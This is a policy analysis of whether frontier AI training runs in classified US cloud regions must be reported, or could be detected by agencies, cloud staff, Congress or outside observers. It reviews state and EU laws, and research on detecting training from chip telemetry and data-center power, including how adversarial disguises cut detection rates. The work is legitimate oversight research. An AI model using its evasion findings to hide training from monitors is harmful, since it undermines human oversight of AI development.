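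All frontier developers, large or not, must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists what the report must contain, including the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

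None of these documents has to include the number of operations or the dates and location of training, so a company could comply fully without revealing that it used a classified region.

SB 53 has no general exemption for defense work, but several provisions limit its effect on such work. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not assess the risk from an agency's lawful use of a model as a weapon. A developer may redact published documents to protect national security or to comply with federal law. It must then describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

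The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a contract forbids a company to disclose that a model exists, the company cannot also publish a report on the model, but if the contract protects only the training data, the company could probably publish most of the report. An agency could therefore remove much of a contractor's reporting duty by writing a broad secrecy clause.

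A federal agency that trains its own model has no duty under SB 53. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has held that states may not tax or regulate the federal government's operations without Congress's consent. States may apply general laws to federal contractors, as long as those laws do not single out contractors for worse treatment or conflict with federal law. SB 53 applies to contractors on the same terms as other developers, and its text gives federal law priority.

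### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law more closely, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under the act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office and the state attorney general will share enforcement against large developers, according to Davis Polk. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

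The main difference for classified work is geographical. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The act would not apply if a company trained a model in Virginia for an agency that used it only at its headquarters there. It might apply if soldiers at Fort Drum, in northern New York, used the same model. New York may have copied California's provisions on federal activity and federal contracts, but the general alignment between the two laws does not establish this.

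Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. The same constitutional limit applies, so Illinois cannot make a federal agency report a training run, whatever duties SB 315 places on companies.

The federal government may also try to remove the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025 that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not itself cancel any state law, which would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

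### The EU AI Act's defense exclusion

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring developers to report a training run. A provider of a general-purpose AI model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP or the provider learns that it will. The Act presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk", so the provider must also test it and report serious incidents.

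Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. If someone later uses such a system for civilian purposes or ordinary policing, the Act covers that use.

The exclusion refers to AI systems, and the Act generally distinguishes a system from the model inside it. The 10²⁵ duty applies to models. A company that sells a general-purpose model to civilian customers in Europe therefore keeps its duties for that model even if it also supplies the model to an army, but the army's targeting or intelligence system built on the model is excluded.

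The answer is less certain when a company trains a general-purpose model solely for a European defense ministry. The company could argue that the exclusion for military systems also covers a model with only military uses, and that delivering the model to one ministry does not place it on the European market. The text gives some support to the opposite view, because the exclusion does not mention models and a paid delivery to a single customer can be a commercial supply. A ministry that trained a model on its own machines for its own use would have a stronger case for exemption, because it would not be supplying the model commercially.

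Adapting an existing model usually creates no new duty to notify. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 500 times the compute in the fine-tuning example.

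### Two cases

The table applies these rules to two American projects in a Top Secret region. In one, a company uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a new general-purpose model for an agency. In the other, the agency receives a commercial model also trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its own staff fine-tune the model with 6 × 10²² FLOP.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Threshold | Company trains a new model for an agency | Agency tunes a company's model |
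|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Companies, to Commerce | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for biological data | Yes | No |
| September 2024 proposal (never in force) | Covered US persons, to Commerce | 10²⁶ FLOP in one run | Yes, but with no classified channel | No, because the run is too small |
| Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord | Participating companies | No mandatory training report | No duty | No duty |
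| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later tuning | Uncertain: depends on the contract and who supplies the model | No new duty for the agency |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, to the public and the state | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later tuning | Uncertain: needs a link to New York | No new duty for the agency |
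| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, to the European Commission | 10²⁵ FLOP | No, if nobody supplies the model in the EU | No |

In the first case, the company is a frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as it starts training with the intention of using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It must publish a transparency report later, when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Handing the finished weights to the agency seems to qualify. But if the agency owned the model from the start and hired the company's engineers to train it on machines that the agency rents, it would be hard to say that the company had made the model available to anyone.

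Some duties also depend on the company's size. An agency could pay a specialist contractor with $100 million in revenue to train the model. The contractor would pass the compute threshold, but unless its affiliates brought total revenue above $500 million, it would not be a large frontier developer and would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of its risk assessments.

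In the second case, the company will normally have published a transparency report when it released the commercial model. Supplying the same model to an agency requires no new report. A new report might be required if the company supplies a substantially modified version, such as one retrained to answer questions about weapons that the public version refuses.

The agency's own fine-tuning does not add to the company's duties, and the company may not know it happened. SB 53 counts later tuning toward a model's total operations, so the tuned version is still a frontier model. But a developer is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. A private contractor that did the same tuning would therefore also fall outside the law if it had trained no frontier model of its own.

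The Pentagon's plan to have AI companies train copies of their models on classified data falls between these cases. The company that built the model would tune it, and that company would already be a frontier developer. California's SB 53 could require a new transparency report if the result were a substantially modified version and the company made it available to the Pentagon. The law does not define "substantially modified", and the contract could prevent the company from publishing the report.

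## Who inside the government and the companies could see a training run?

The agency that orders a training run can see all of it, and the cloud company whose chips it uses can see roughly how big it is. Inspectors general have the legal power to find out the rest, but they first have to know to ask. The congressional committees that approve the money would probably hear of a very large run, mainly because of its cost. No public rule requires any of these overseers to record how much computing power was used to train a model or what the model can do.

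A run's rough cost helps in judging what each of them would notice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,000 H100-class chips for 90 days uses about 69 million chip-hours. Commercial customers pay roughly $2 to $3 per chip-hour, so the run would cost around $140 million to $210 million, and probably more in a classified region. The fine-tuning job in the earlier example, at 6 × 10²² FLOP, uses about 42,000 chip-hours and would cost around $100,000.

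### The agency running the job

The engineers who run the job know the model's design, its training data and how it performs on tests. Their program manager knows what the model is for and what it costs. Senior officials may know much less, because agencies limit access to secret work to people who need it for their jobs, and an agency head may never ask how many operations a training run took. If a contractor does the training, the agency's access to test results and records depends on the contract.

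Other agencies may find out later. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs agencies to share the AI they customize or build with other national security agencies where possible. It also gives officials 120 days to start exchanges for passing data and models between classified networks. The exchanges are for uses common to many agencies, so a model for one agency's secret operation would probably not be included.

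### The cloud operator's cleared staff

The provider would know about a very large run before it started, because a customer would have to arrange with the company to rent 32,000 linked chips in a classified region, and the company might have to move other customers or install equipment. Once the run begins, cleared staff can follow it in the billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, finds that cloud companies' existing data cover the core indicators a regulator would need.

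Staff can't be sure from billing records what type of job a customer is running. Thousands of chips might be training a model, answering questions with a finished one (inference), or simulating a nuclear explosion. Staff can narrow this down without opening the customer's files, because these jobs use the machines differently. In training, all the chips work on the same step, exchange results over the network and start the next step together, about once a second in a large run. Inference is less regular because requests arrive at random and small groups of chips handle them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests taking measurements from the chips or network switches.

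Training also needs about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, however the customer arranges the work, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. This is because the chips have to work out how to adjust the model's parameters as well as compute its prediction.

Researchers tested whether nine readings that Nvidia chips provide by default, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, are enough to identify training. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models and used them to build a classifier, a program that sorts jobs by type. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, missing about 1 percent of training runs and wrongly flagging about 3 percent of other jobs as training. The readings contain no code, training data or model weights.

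If a provider checked every job, even a 3 percent error rate would produce many false alerts. Among 1,000 ordinary jobs and 10 training runs, the classifier would flag about 31 ordinary jobs and nearly all the training runs, so three in four alerts would be false. A provider interested only in very large runs could ignore any job on fewer than, say, 10,000 chips, which would leave few enough jobs for staff to ask the customer about each one.

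The classifier's accuracy fell when Rahman and Tajdari disguised training as other work. In the hardest tests, they used their knowledge of how the classifier worked to design the disguise, and the classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of the runs. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised jobs that used several chips together, and these jobs matter more for large models. However, their largest machine had eight chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

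In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing to a single H200, the chip that Microsoft offers in its Secret and Top Secret clouds. Their clip-on probe took ten million samples a second. Their classifier used five seconds of data to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was most distinctive at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters.

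This experiment covered only one chip, and somebody has to attach the probe by hand. A provider's staff could do that in a classified region, but security officials might object. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover a model's design and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. A spy might therefore be able to exploit recordings made to help a regulator identify training.

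Another approach is to ask the customer to declare its workloads and then check for departures from the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests detectors that do this, alongside a classifier that learns from labeled examples of training. Checking against a declaration might suit an agency that had agreed to run only inference in a region, because the provider would not need examples of secret training jobs.

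Training creates a rhythm in the electricity use of a whole data center. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center's power use and wrote a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a data center that did no large training would set off about three false alarms daily. A provider would get better results by combining readings over a longer period. Over a full day, the program caught at least 87 percent of runs under the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run.

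Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated data. Their program also looks for a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it. That could be a particular problem in classified regions, because physics simulations often alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons is a cloud customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulations.

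These experiments distinguish training from other work, but they don't show whether the customer is building a new model or fine-tuning an old one. The provider can often work that out from the number of chips and the length of the job, but it can't tell what the finished model can do from any of these measurements. In a classified region, secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than accuracy, because the company's lawyers and AI safety staff may lack the clearance to hear what a cleared engineer has noticed.

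### What business records revealed about an Israeli customer

A recent case at Microsoft shows how much a cloud company can learn from its own records. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians, which Microsoft's terms of service prohibit. Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military by interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, and had reported in May that it found no evidence that the customer had broken its terms (Microsoft, 2025). After the Guardian report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review.

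The new review did not include the customer's files either. Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it relied on financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including details of the defense ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith also acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

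The company's records could therefore support an allegation once somebody had made it, but without the allegation, a review based on documents and interviews had found nothing. The records also did not establish what was in the stored files. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that neither the company nor its lawyers looked at the files' contents, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* lists those contents among the open questions.

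A large training run would be easier to find in business records than a surveillance project would be, because an order for tens of thousands of chips is much more unusual than an order for storage. Its purpose would be just as hard to establish. Microsoft's lawyers could read the relevant invoices and emails in the Israeli case because it concerned the commercial cloud. In a Top Secret region, some of the most useful messages would be on a classified network, and the lawyers would need clearances and probably the agency's permission to read them. A newspaper would also be less likely to prompt a review, since anyone who told it about the run could go to prison.

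Microsoft said in May that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government does in clouds run by other companies. Google would likewise be unable to see how an agency uses its air-gapped product if the agency runs it.

One of Microsoft's follow-up measures is to look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States, so that employees understand how to handle clearance requirements in their work. Microsoft does not say what prompted this, but a government's secrecy rules can easily stop a cleared employee from answering an employer's questions.

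### The AI developer's cleared staff

How much an AI developer can see depends on who does the training. Under the Pentagon's plan to train commercial models on secret data, the developer's engineers might watch the training logs and test results. They would be better placed than anyone at the cloud company to notice that a model had gained a dangerous ability. But they would rarely have access, and the Pentagon might keep some tests to itself, because questions and answers drawn from secret reports are also secret.

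If an agency's own staff fine-tune a model after the developer delivers it, the developer may see none of the training. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement concerns control of the system, so a company could still ask for notice of further training, but an agency would have little reason to agree. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which may discourage companies from insisting.

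Companies have some bargaining power. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the government depends on AI infrastructure it does not own and cannot easily walk away from. A developer might be able to negotiate for test results if an agency badly needed its model.

### What accreditation examines

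Accrediting officials know a region's security better than almost anyone outside the company that runs it, but their job is to protect information. Two standards apply to AWS's Secret cloud. The Defense Department's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide lists the protections a provider needs at each impact level. At Impact Level 6 (IL6), these include cleared staff and separation from unclassified networks. Under Intelligence Community Directive 503, intelligence agencies weigh a system's security risks against the needs of the mission.

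In both cases, assessors ask how well the system guards against disclosure, tampering and loss of service. They check who can log in, how the system records what users do, how quickly staff repair software flaws, and who can enter the building. An authorizing official then reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Normally the provider's cloud needs one authorization decision, and the system an agency builds on it needs another. The agency's authorizing official may well learn that the system will train AI models, because the agency has to describe the system's purpose, software and data. The official would want to know who could copy the finished weights, and whether a model trained on Top Secret reports might repeat them to someone with only a Secret clearance. Neither the number of operations in the training run nor the model's ability to help design a weapon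 affects these questions. Once authorized, the system can train more models without a new decision, as long as its hardware, software and types of data stay much the same.

In June 2026 the White House reorganized the security of classified systems but did not extend it to models. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established an interagency committee that sets security requirements for national security systems, and made the director of the National Security Agency the "National Manager" for those systems. The director can request information from agencies and, after informing an agency's chief information officer, examine its systems for weaknesses. Every agency must keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems and let the director see it. The inventory must include at least the number of systems, and training a new model on an existing system would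 not change that number.

NSPM-12 treats some of the most sensitive clouds separately, even on security. It directs the committee to collect recommended security settings from accredited cloud providers, except those that support compartmented intelligence missions. The committee must negotiate with the CIA over the commercial cloud services it provides to other agencies. NSPM-12 also calls for a report, due in September 2026, on Secret and Top Secret cloud services for civilian agencies. The report was to be coordinated with a plan for advanced AI computing, so it might describe how much capacity those agencies have.

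Accreditation could eventually depend more on what models do. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence until early October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work to the White House for review. The memorandum does not tell agencies to send in the results of each test.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The Biden administration tried to give the White House a better view of how national security agencies use AI. Its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, came with a framework that banned some uses and set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" ones. Agencies had to inventory their high-impact uses every year.

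NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum on June 5, 2026, along with "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework and its inventory. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates".

The inventory would have been a poor guide to training runs anyway. It listed high-impact uses, such as tracking individuals, so a model could appear in it only once an agency had decided on such a use. Even a very large model could have been missing if the agency that trained it had not yet used it, or had used it only for translation.

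NSPM-11 ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements", within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The responsible officials do not appear to have published one, though they may have issued a classified policy. The memorandum also called for a classified annex. The new policy is supposed to resemble, where appropriate, the White House budget office's M-25-21, which governs AI at ordinary agencies and requires a yearly inventory of AI uses. A similar inventory might therefore return for national security systems, but it would probably list uses again rather than training runs.

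Observers disagree about the administration's general direction. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration's June directives as a sign of greater caution. The change mattered less for training runs than for safeguards on use, because the 2024 inventory had not covered training runs either.

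### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

An inspector general audits an agency from within and reports to its head and to Congress. The inspectors general of the CIA, the Defense Department and the intelligence community as a whole have legal access to their agencies' records, including classified ones. An inspector general who asked about a training run could therefore obtain its cost, size and test results. But auditors choose their subjects from known programs, complaints and requests from Congress, and a secret run might not come up in any of these.

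An agency head can also stop an inquiry in some circumstances. The CIA director may do so to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. That explanation could alert Congress to a training run it would otherwise have missed.

Cleared employees and contractors can start an inquiry by taking an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can pass it on to the intelligence committees. The law defines an urgent concern as, among other things, a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. It excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An engineer could probably use this route to report that managers had hidden a failed safety test, but would have a much weaker case if the only complaint was that the agency should not build such a powerful model.

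The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. It has staff with security clearances and regularly reviews secret Pentagon programs, so it might come across a large training run while studying how the Defense Department buys computing power. Its access to intelligence agencies is weaker. It cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Under Intelligence Community Directive 114, agencies should generally cooperate with GAO but usually not support its reviews of core activities such as collection, analysis and intelligence funding. A model that analyzes intercepted messages would fall within those activities.

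### What the law requires agencies to tell Congress

Under the National Security Act of 1947, intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". The act does not define "significant" or mention computing power. Agencies decide case by case whether to send a formal notice.

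Suppose the CIA trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP to analyze intercepted messages. The better view is that building a major new tool for analyzing intelligence is itself an intelligence activity, and one this large and novel is probably significant, so the congressional intelligence committees could expect to hear about it before it started. The agency could argue instead that this is a purchase of information technology, which is too routine for a formal notice. If it did notify the committees, it could meet its duty by describing the model's purpose and cost, without giving the FLOP count or the results of any test for dangerous abilities. The committees could ask for these, and the agency would have to provide them unless it claimed that they involved exceptionally sensitive matters. Fine-tuning an existing model for $100,000 would almost certainly not prompt a notice.

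Covert action has stricter rules. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and report it to Congress, though in extraordinary circumstances the report can go to only eight congressional leaders. Covert action means trying to influence events abroad while hiding the American role, so training a model would not by itself count. If the CIA built a model for a covert operation, the finding could describe the operation and mention the model briefly or not at all.

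The Pentagon's clearest duty to inform Congress covers special access programs. The Defense Department must notify the armed services and appropriations committees and wait 30 days before starting one. Its yearly report to them must include a brief description of each program, its milestones and its costs. If the secretary of defense waives this requirement for an especially sensitive program, the chair and senior minority member of each committee still receive the information. Intelligence agencies must similarly notify Congress before they create a controlled access program, their equivalent of a special access program.

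These duties depend on how tightly an agency restricts information, not on the size of a model. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in an ordinary Top Secret program would not trigger them. If a special access program ran a small fine-tuning job, the committees would know about the program, but the job itself might never appear in a report.

The budget probably gives Congress its best chance of noticing a large run. Intelligence agencies may generally spend money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized, which normally means that the activity and the amount appeared in a budget request. To move money from another activity, an agency must notify the committees. An agency would find it hard to spend $200 million on a run without requesting the money or notifying the committees.

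The budget request might describe the training run as cloud computing or data analysis. A $200 million run would be less than 0.3 percent of the $76.5 billion that Congress gave the national intelligence program for the 2024 fiscal year. Committee staff who read the request would see a large computing cost and could ask what it was for. If the agency had already paid for a block of chips for several purposes, the run would add nothing to that cost.

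The table shows what each observer could see of a large training run in a region that a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle operates. "If they ask" means the observer can request the information but does not receive it routinely.

| Observer | Customer | Money spent | Chip-hours | Type of job | Model and test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency running the job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, subject to the contract if a contractor does the training |
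| Cloud operator's cleared staff | Yes | Yes, for computing | Yes | Probably, for a large run | No |
| AI developer's cleared staff, if they do the training | Yes | Their own contract | Probably | Yes | Mostly, but perhaps not secret tests |
| AI developer's cleared staff, if the agency does the training | Yes, from the sale of the model | No | No | No | No |
| Accrediting officials | Yes | No | No | Perhaps, from the system's description | No |
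| Inspectors general | If they ask | If they ask | If they ask | If they ask | If they ask, unless the agency head stops the inquiry |
| Government Accountability Office | If they ask, mainly at the Pentagon | If they ask, mainly at the Pentagon | If they ask, mainly at the Pentagon | If they ask, mainly at the Pentagon | Unlikely for intelligence work |
| Intelligence committees | Yes, for intelligence agencies | Yes, perhaps within a larger item | If they ask | Probably, for a very large run | If they ask |
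| Armed services committees | Yes, for the Pentagon | Yes, perhaps within a larger item | If they ask | Perhaps, from program descriptions | If they ask |
| Appropriations committees | Yes | Yes, perhaps within a larger item | If they ask | Perhaps, from budget requests | If they ask |

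## What could outsiders and treaty inspectors detect?

Outsiders can often find a large data center and estimate how much computing equipment it could power, but they have much more difficulty establishing that someone has trained a large model there. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the step from locating a data center to determining its use a "large leap" in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Classified regions present this problem because companies advertise that the regions exist but keep quiet about what customers do there. Treaty inspectors could learn more than journalists or researchers, but no treaty on AI training exists, and most proposals for one contain little about classified sites.

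### Satellite and thermal images

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data center needs cooling equipment, usually on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, looks for this equipment in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. The combination distinguishes data centers from warehouses and factories. Repeated images show when a site is under construction, and Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to learn when it starts operating.

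*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. At 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a test of a single computer program, which recognized every larger data center in its test images and missed all four smaller ones. A hall built for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would draw about 45 megawatts and should be visible. A thousand chips, enough for the fine-tuning job in the earlier example, would draw about 1.4 megawatts and probably attract no attention.

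The capacity of Amazon's buildings is harder to estimate from outside. Epoch reports that the standard Amazon data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch's researchers can still recognize the buildings by comparing them with known ones, as they did in Mississippi, but their method for estimating power does not cover this design. If Amazon also uses this design for classified regions, an outsider could find a building and still have little idea of its capacity.

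Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider thermal images promising because the heat from computing is difficult to mask. The images can show that machines are running, but they may not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions with a finished one, since either can produce a similar amount of heat.

### How Epoch AI estimates power

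Epoch starts with the type, size and number of cooling units in an image. Manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products link those features to cooling capacity, and from that Epoch calculates IT power, the electricity that goes to the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. When Epoch doesn't know which chips a building contains, it infers them from the owner and the opening date, then estimates how many the building's power could support.

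In theory, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. In practice, estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figures, but Epoch tuned the model partly on those figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy. Epoch's own analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Mistakes about equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another, and it corrected the figure after noticing that the building was too small for that much power.

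Neither Epoch's methodology nor its summary of the 96 data centers it covers mentions classified regions. Some could be in the data without a label, since a secure hall on a commercial campus would add to the campus's total. Others are probably missing, because Epoch finds sites mainly through company announcements, news, other databases and social media. It also mostly covers data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, and most of the American classified regions are older. Epoch says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, a range that includes the 45-megawatt hall. It estimates that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

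Epoch's separate list of large chip clusters relies on research papers, news, press releases and public rankings of supercomputers. A secret cluster of 32,000 H100s would easily be large enough to qualify, but it would not be listed unless someone published its existence. Commercial analysts may know more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies and does not make it public.

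### Grid connections and permits

Data centers leave records with local governments. Their backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, which lists the generators' number and capacity, and the application may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Epoch checks its cooling estimates against the generators, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than they would need at full load.

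Public records have revealed details of a secret facility before. Planning documents for the National Security Agency's data center in Bluffdale, Utah, listed its power supply as 65 megawatts, and in 2014 a state committee ordered the city to release the site's water records to the Salt Lake Tribune. The power and water figures showed roughly how large the center was, but not what its computers were doing.

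A permit for a commercial campus names the owner but need not name the tenants, so an intelligence agency renting space from Amazon would not have to appear on it. Federal sites must generally follow local air pollution rules, but the president can exempt an individual source if the country's paramount interest requires it. Presidents have used a similar power under hazardous waste law since 1995 to protect a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada.

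It is hard to identify a data center's work from its electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten note that many other customers draw 10 megawatts around the clock, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The world also has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size or larger. Training creates a distinctive rhythm in a data center's power draw, which Kimpson and colleagues detected in simulations, but they assumed a meter that takes about ten readings a second. An ordinary utility meter records a total every 15 minutes or every hour, which averages out the rhythm. Someone would have to install a faster meter with the consent of the site's owner or the utility.

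### Chip sales

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so sales can be easier to follow than buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

Outsiders can usually identify the owner of a classified region run by a cloud company easily. They know that Amazon and Microsoft own enormous numbers of chips, but not which buildings the chips went to. The 32,000 chips needed for the large run would be only about 0.16 percent of the world total. Amazon can also use its own Trainium chips, which don't appear in Nvidia's sales.

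Wasil and colleagues suggest watching customs records and large payments for AI hardware, which could reveal a surge of imports into a country with few declared data centers. They would reveal much less in the United States, where a few thousand extra chips for a Top Secret region would arrive among millions of others and can move from a company warehouse to a classified data hall without crossing a border.

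### Budgets and contract notices

Government spending records show that agencies buy classified cloud services and roughly how much they might spend. In December 2022, the Pentagon awarded a joint cloud contract worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, covering work at every classification level. Because that ceiling applies to all four companies and many kinds of service over several years, an outsider can't work out the number of chips from it.

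Individual orders would be more revealing, but agencies do not publish classified contract data. The intelligence agencies disclose little beyond their total budgets. A $200 million training run might therefore appear in no public record, and an agency that trained on capacity it had already bought would not need a new contract. Construction notices or job openings for cleared AI engineers could suggest that an agency was preparing for training, though engineers who run finished models have many of the same skills.

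### Leaks

People can disclose facts that don't appear in images or records, such as what a model is for. In August 2013, the Washington Post published parts of the intelligence agencies' secret budget request for that year, which Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. The $52.6 billion request listed spending by agency. A similar leak today might name a large training run.

Outsiders can't rely on accounts from sources, and they would have trouble checking them. A source may know only part of a project, or may describe a plan that the agency later drops. The March 2026 report on the Pentagon's training plan, for example, left open whether any training had taken place.

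Wasil and colleagues propose protecting and paying whistleblowers. Their example is the $83 million that three people received for exposing how the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The comparison works for an employee of a commercial AI company who reports an illegal run to a regulator, but a reward would do little for a cleared employee, who would still risk prison. Baker and colleagues warn that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

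### A 45-megawatt run on a large campus

Images, permits and chip records all measure how much computing a site could do. They may still mislead if the classified hall shares a campus with commercial ones, and cloud providers do not publish whether any of their halls do. A classified hall could occupy a separately secured building on a larger site, since the region's isolation concerns its networks and who may enter.

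The table compares the 45-megawatt run with three sites from Epoch AI's data. The sites are included only to show scale, and nobody has publicly linked them to classified work. The last column uses Epoch's estimate that a data center's average power draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, because machines sit idle or need maintenance.

| Site | IT power | Run's share of capacity | Difference between 60 and 80 percent use |
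|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 4.3% | 207 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 7.1% | 127 MW |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia (DayOne) | 473 MW | 9.5% | 95 MW |

At each site, power use normally varies by at least twice what the whole run would draw. The run's true share of capacity would be slightly smaller than the table shows, because the 45 megawatts includes cooling and Epoch's figures do not.

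The uncertainty in the estimates is also larger than the run's 45 megawatts. If Epoch estimated a campus's power at 500 megawatts, a factor of 1.4 in either direction would give a range of about 357 to 700 megawatts. An observer could not reliably find the run by subtracting commercial customers' use from that total. Even at commercial sites, Epoch often doesn't know who uses a data center or what portion they use.

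A classified hall on its own site would be easier to study. An outsider who knew that an agency used the whole building could estimate the largest training run the building could support, but could only guess whether the agency had trained a model there.

### What AI treaty proposals would require

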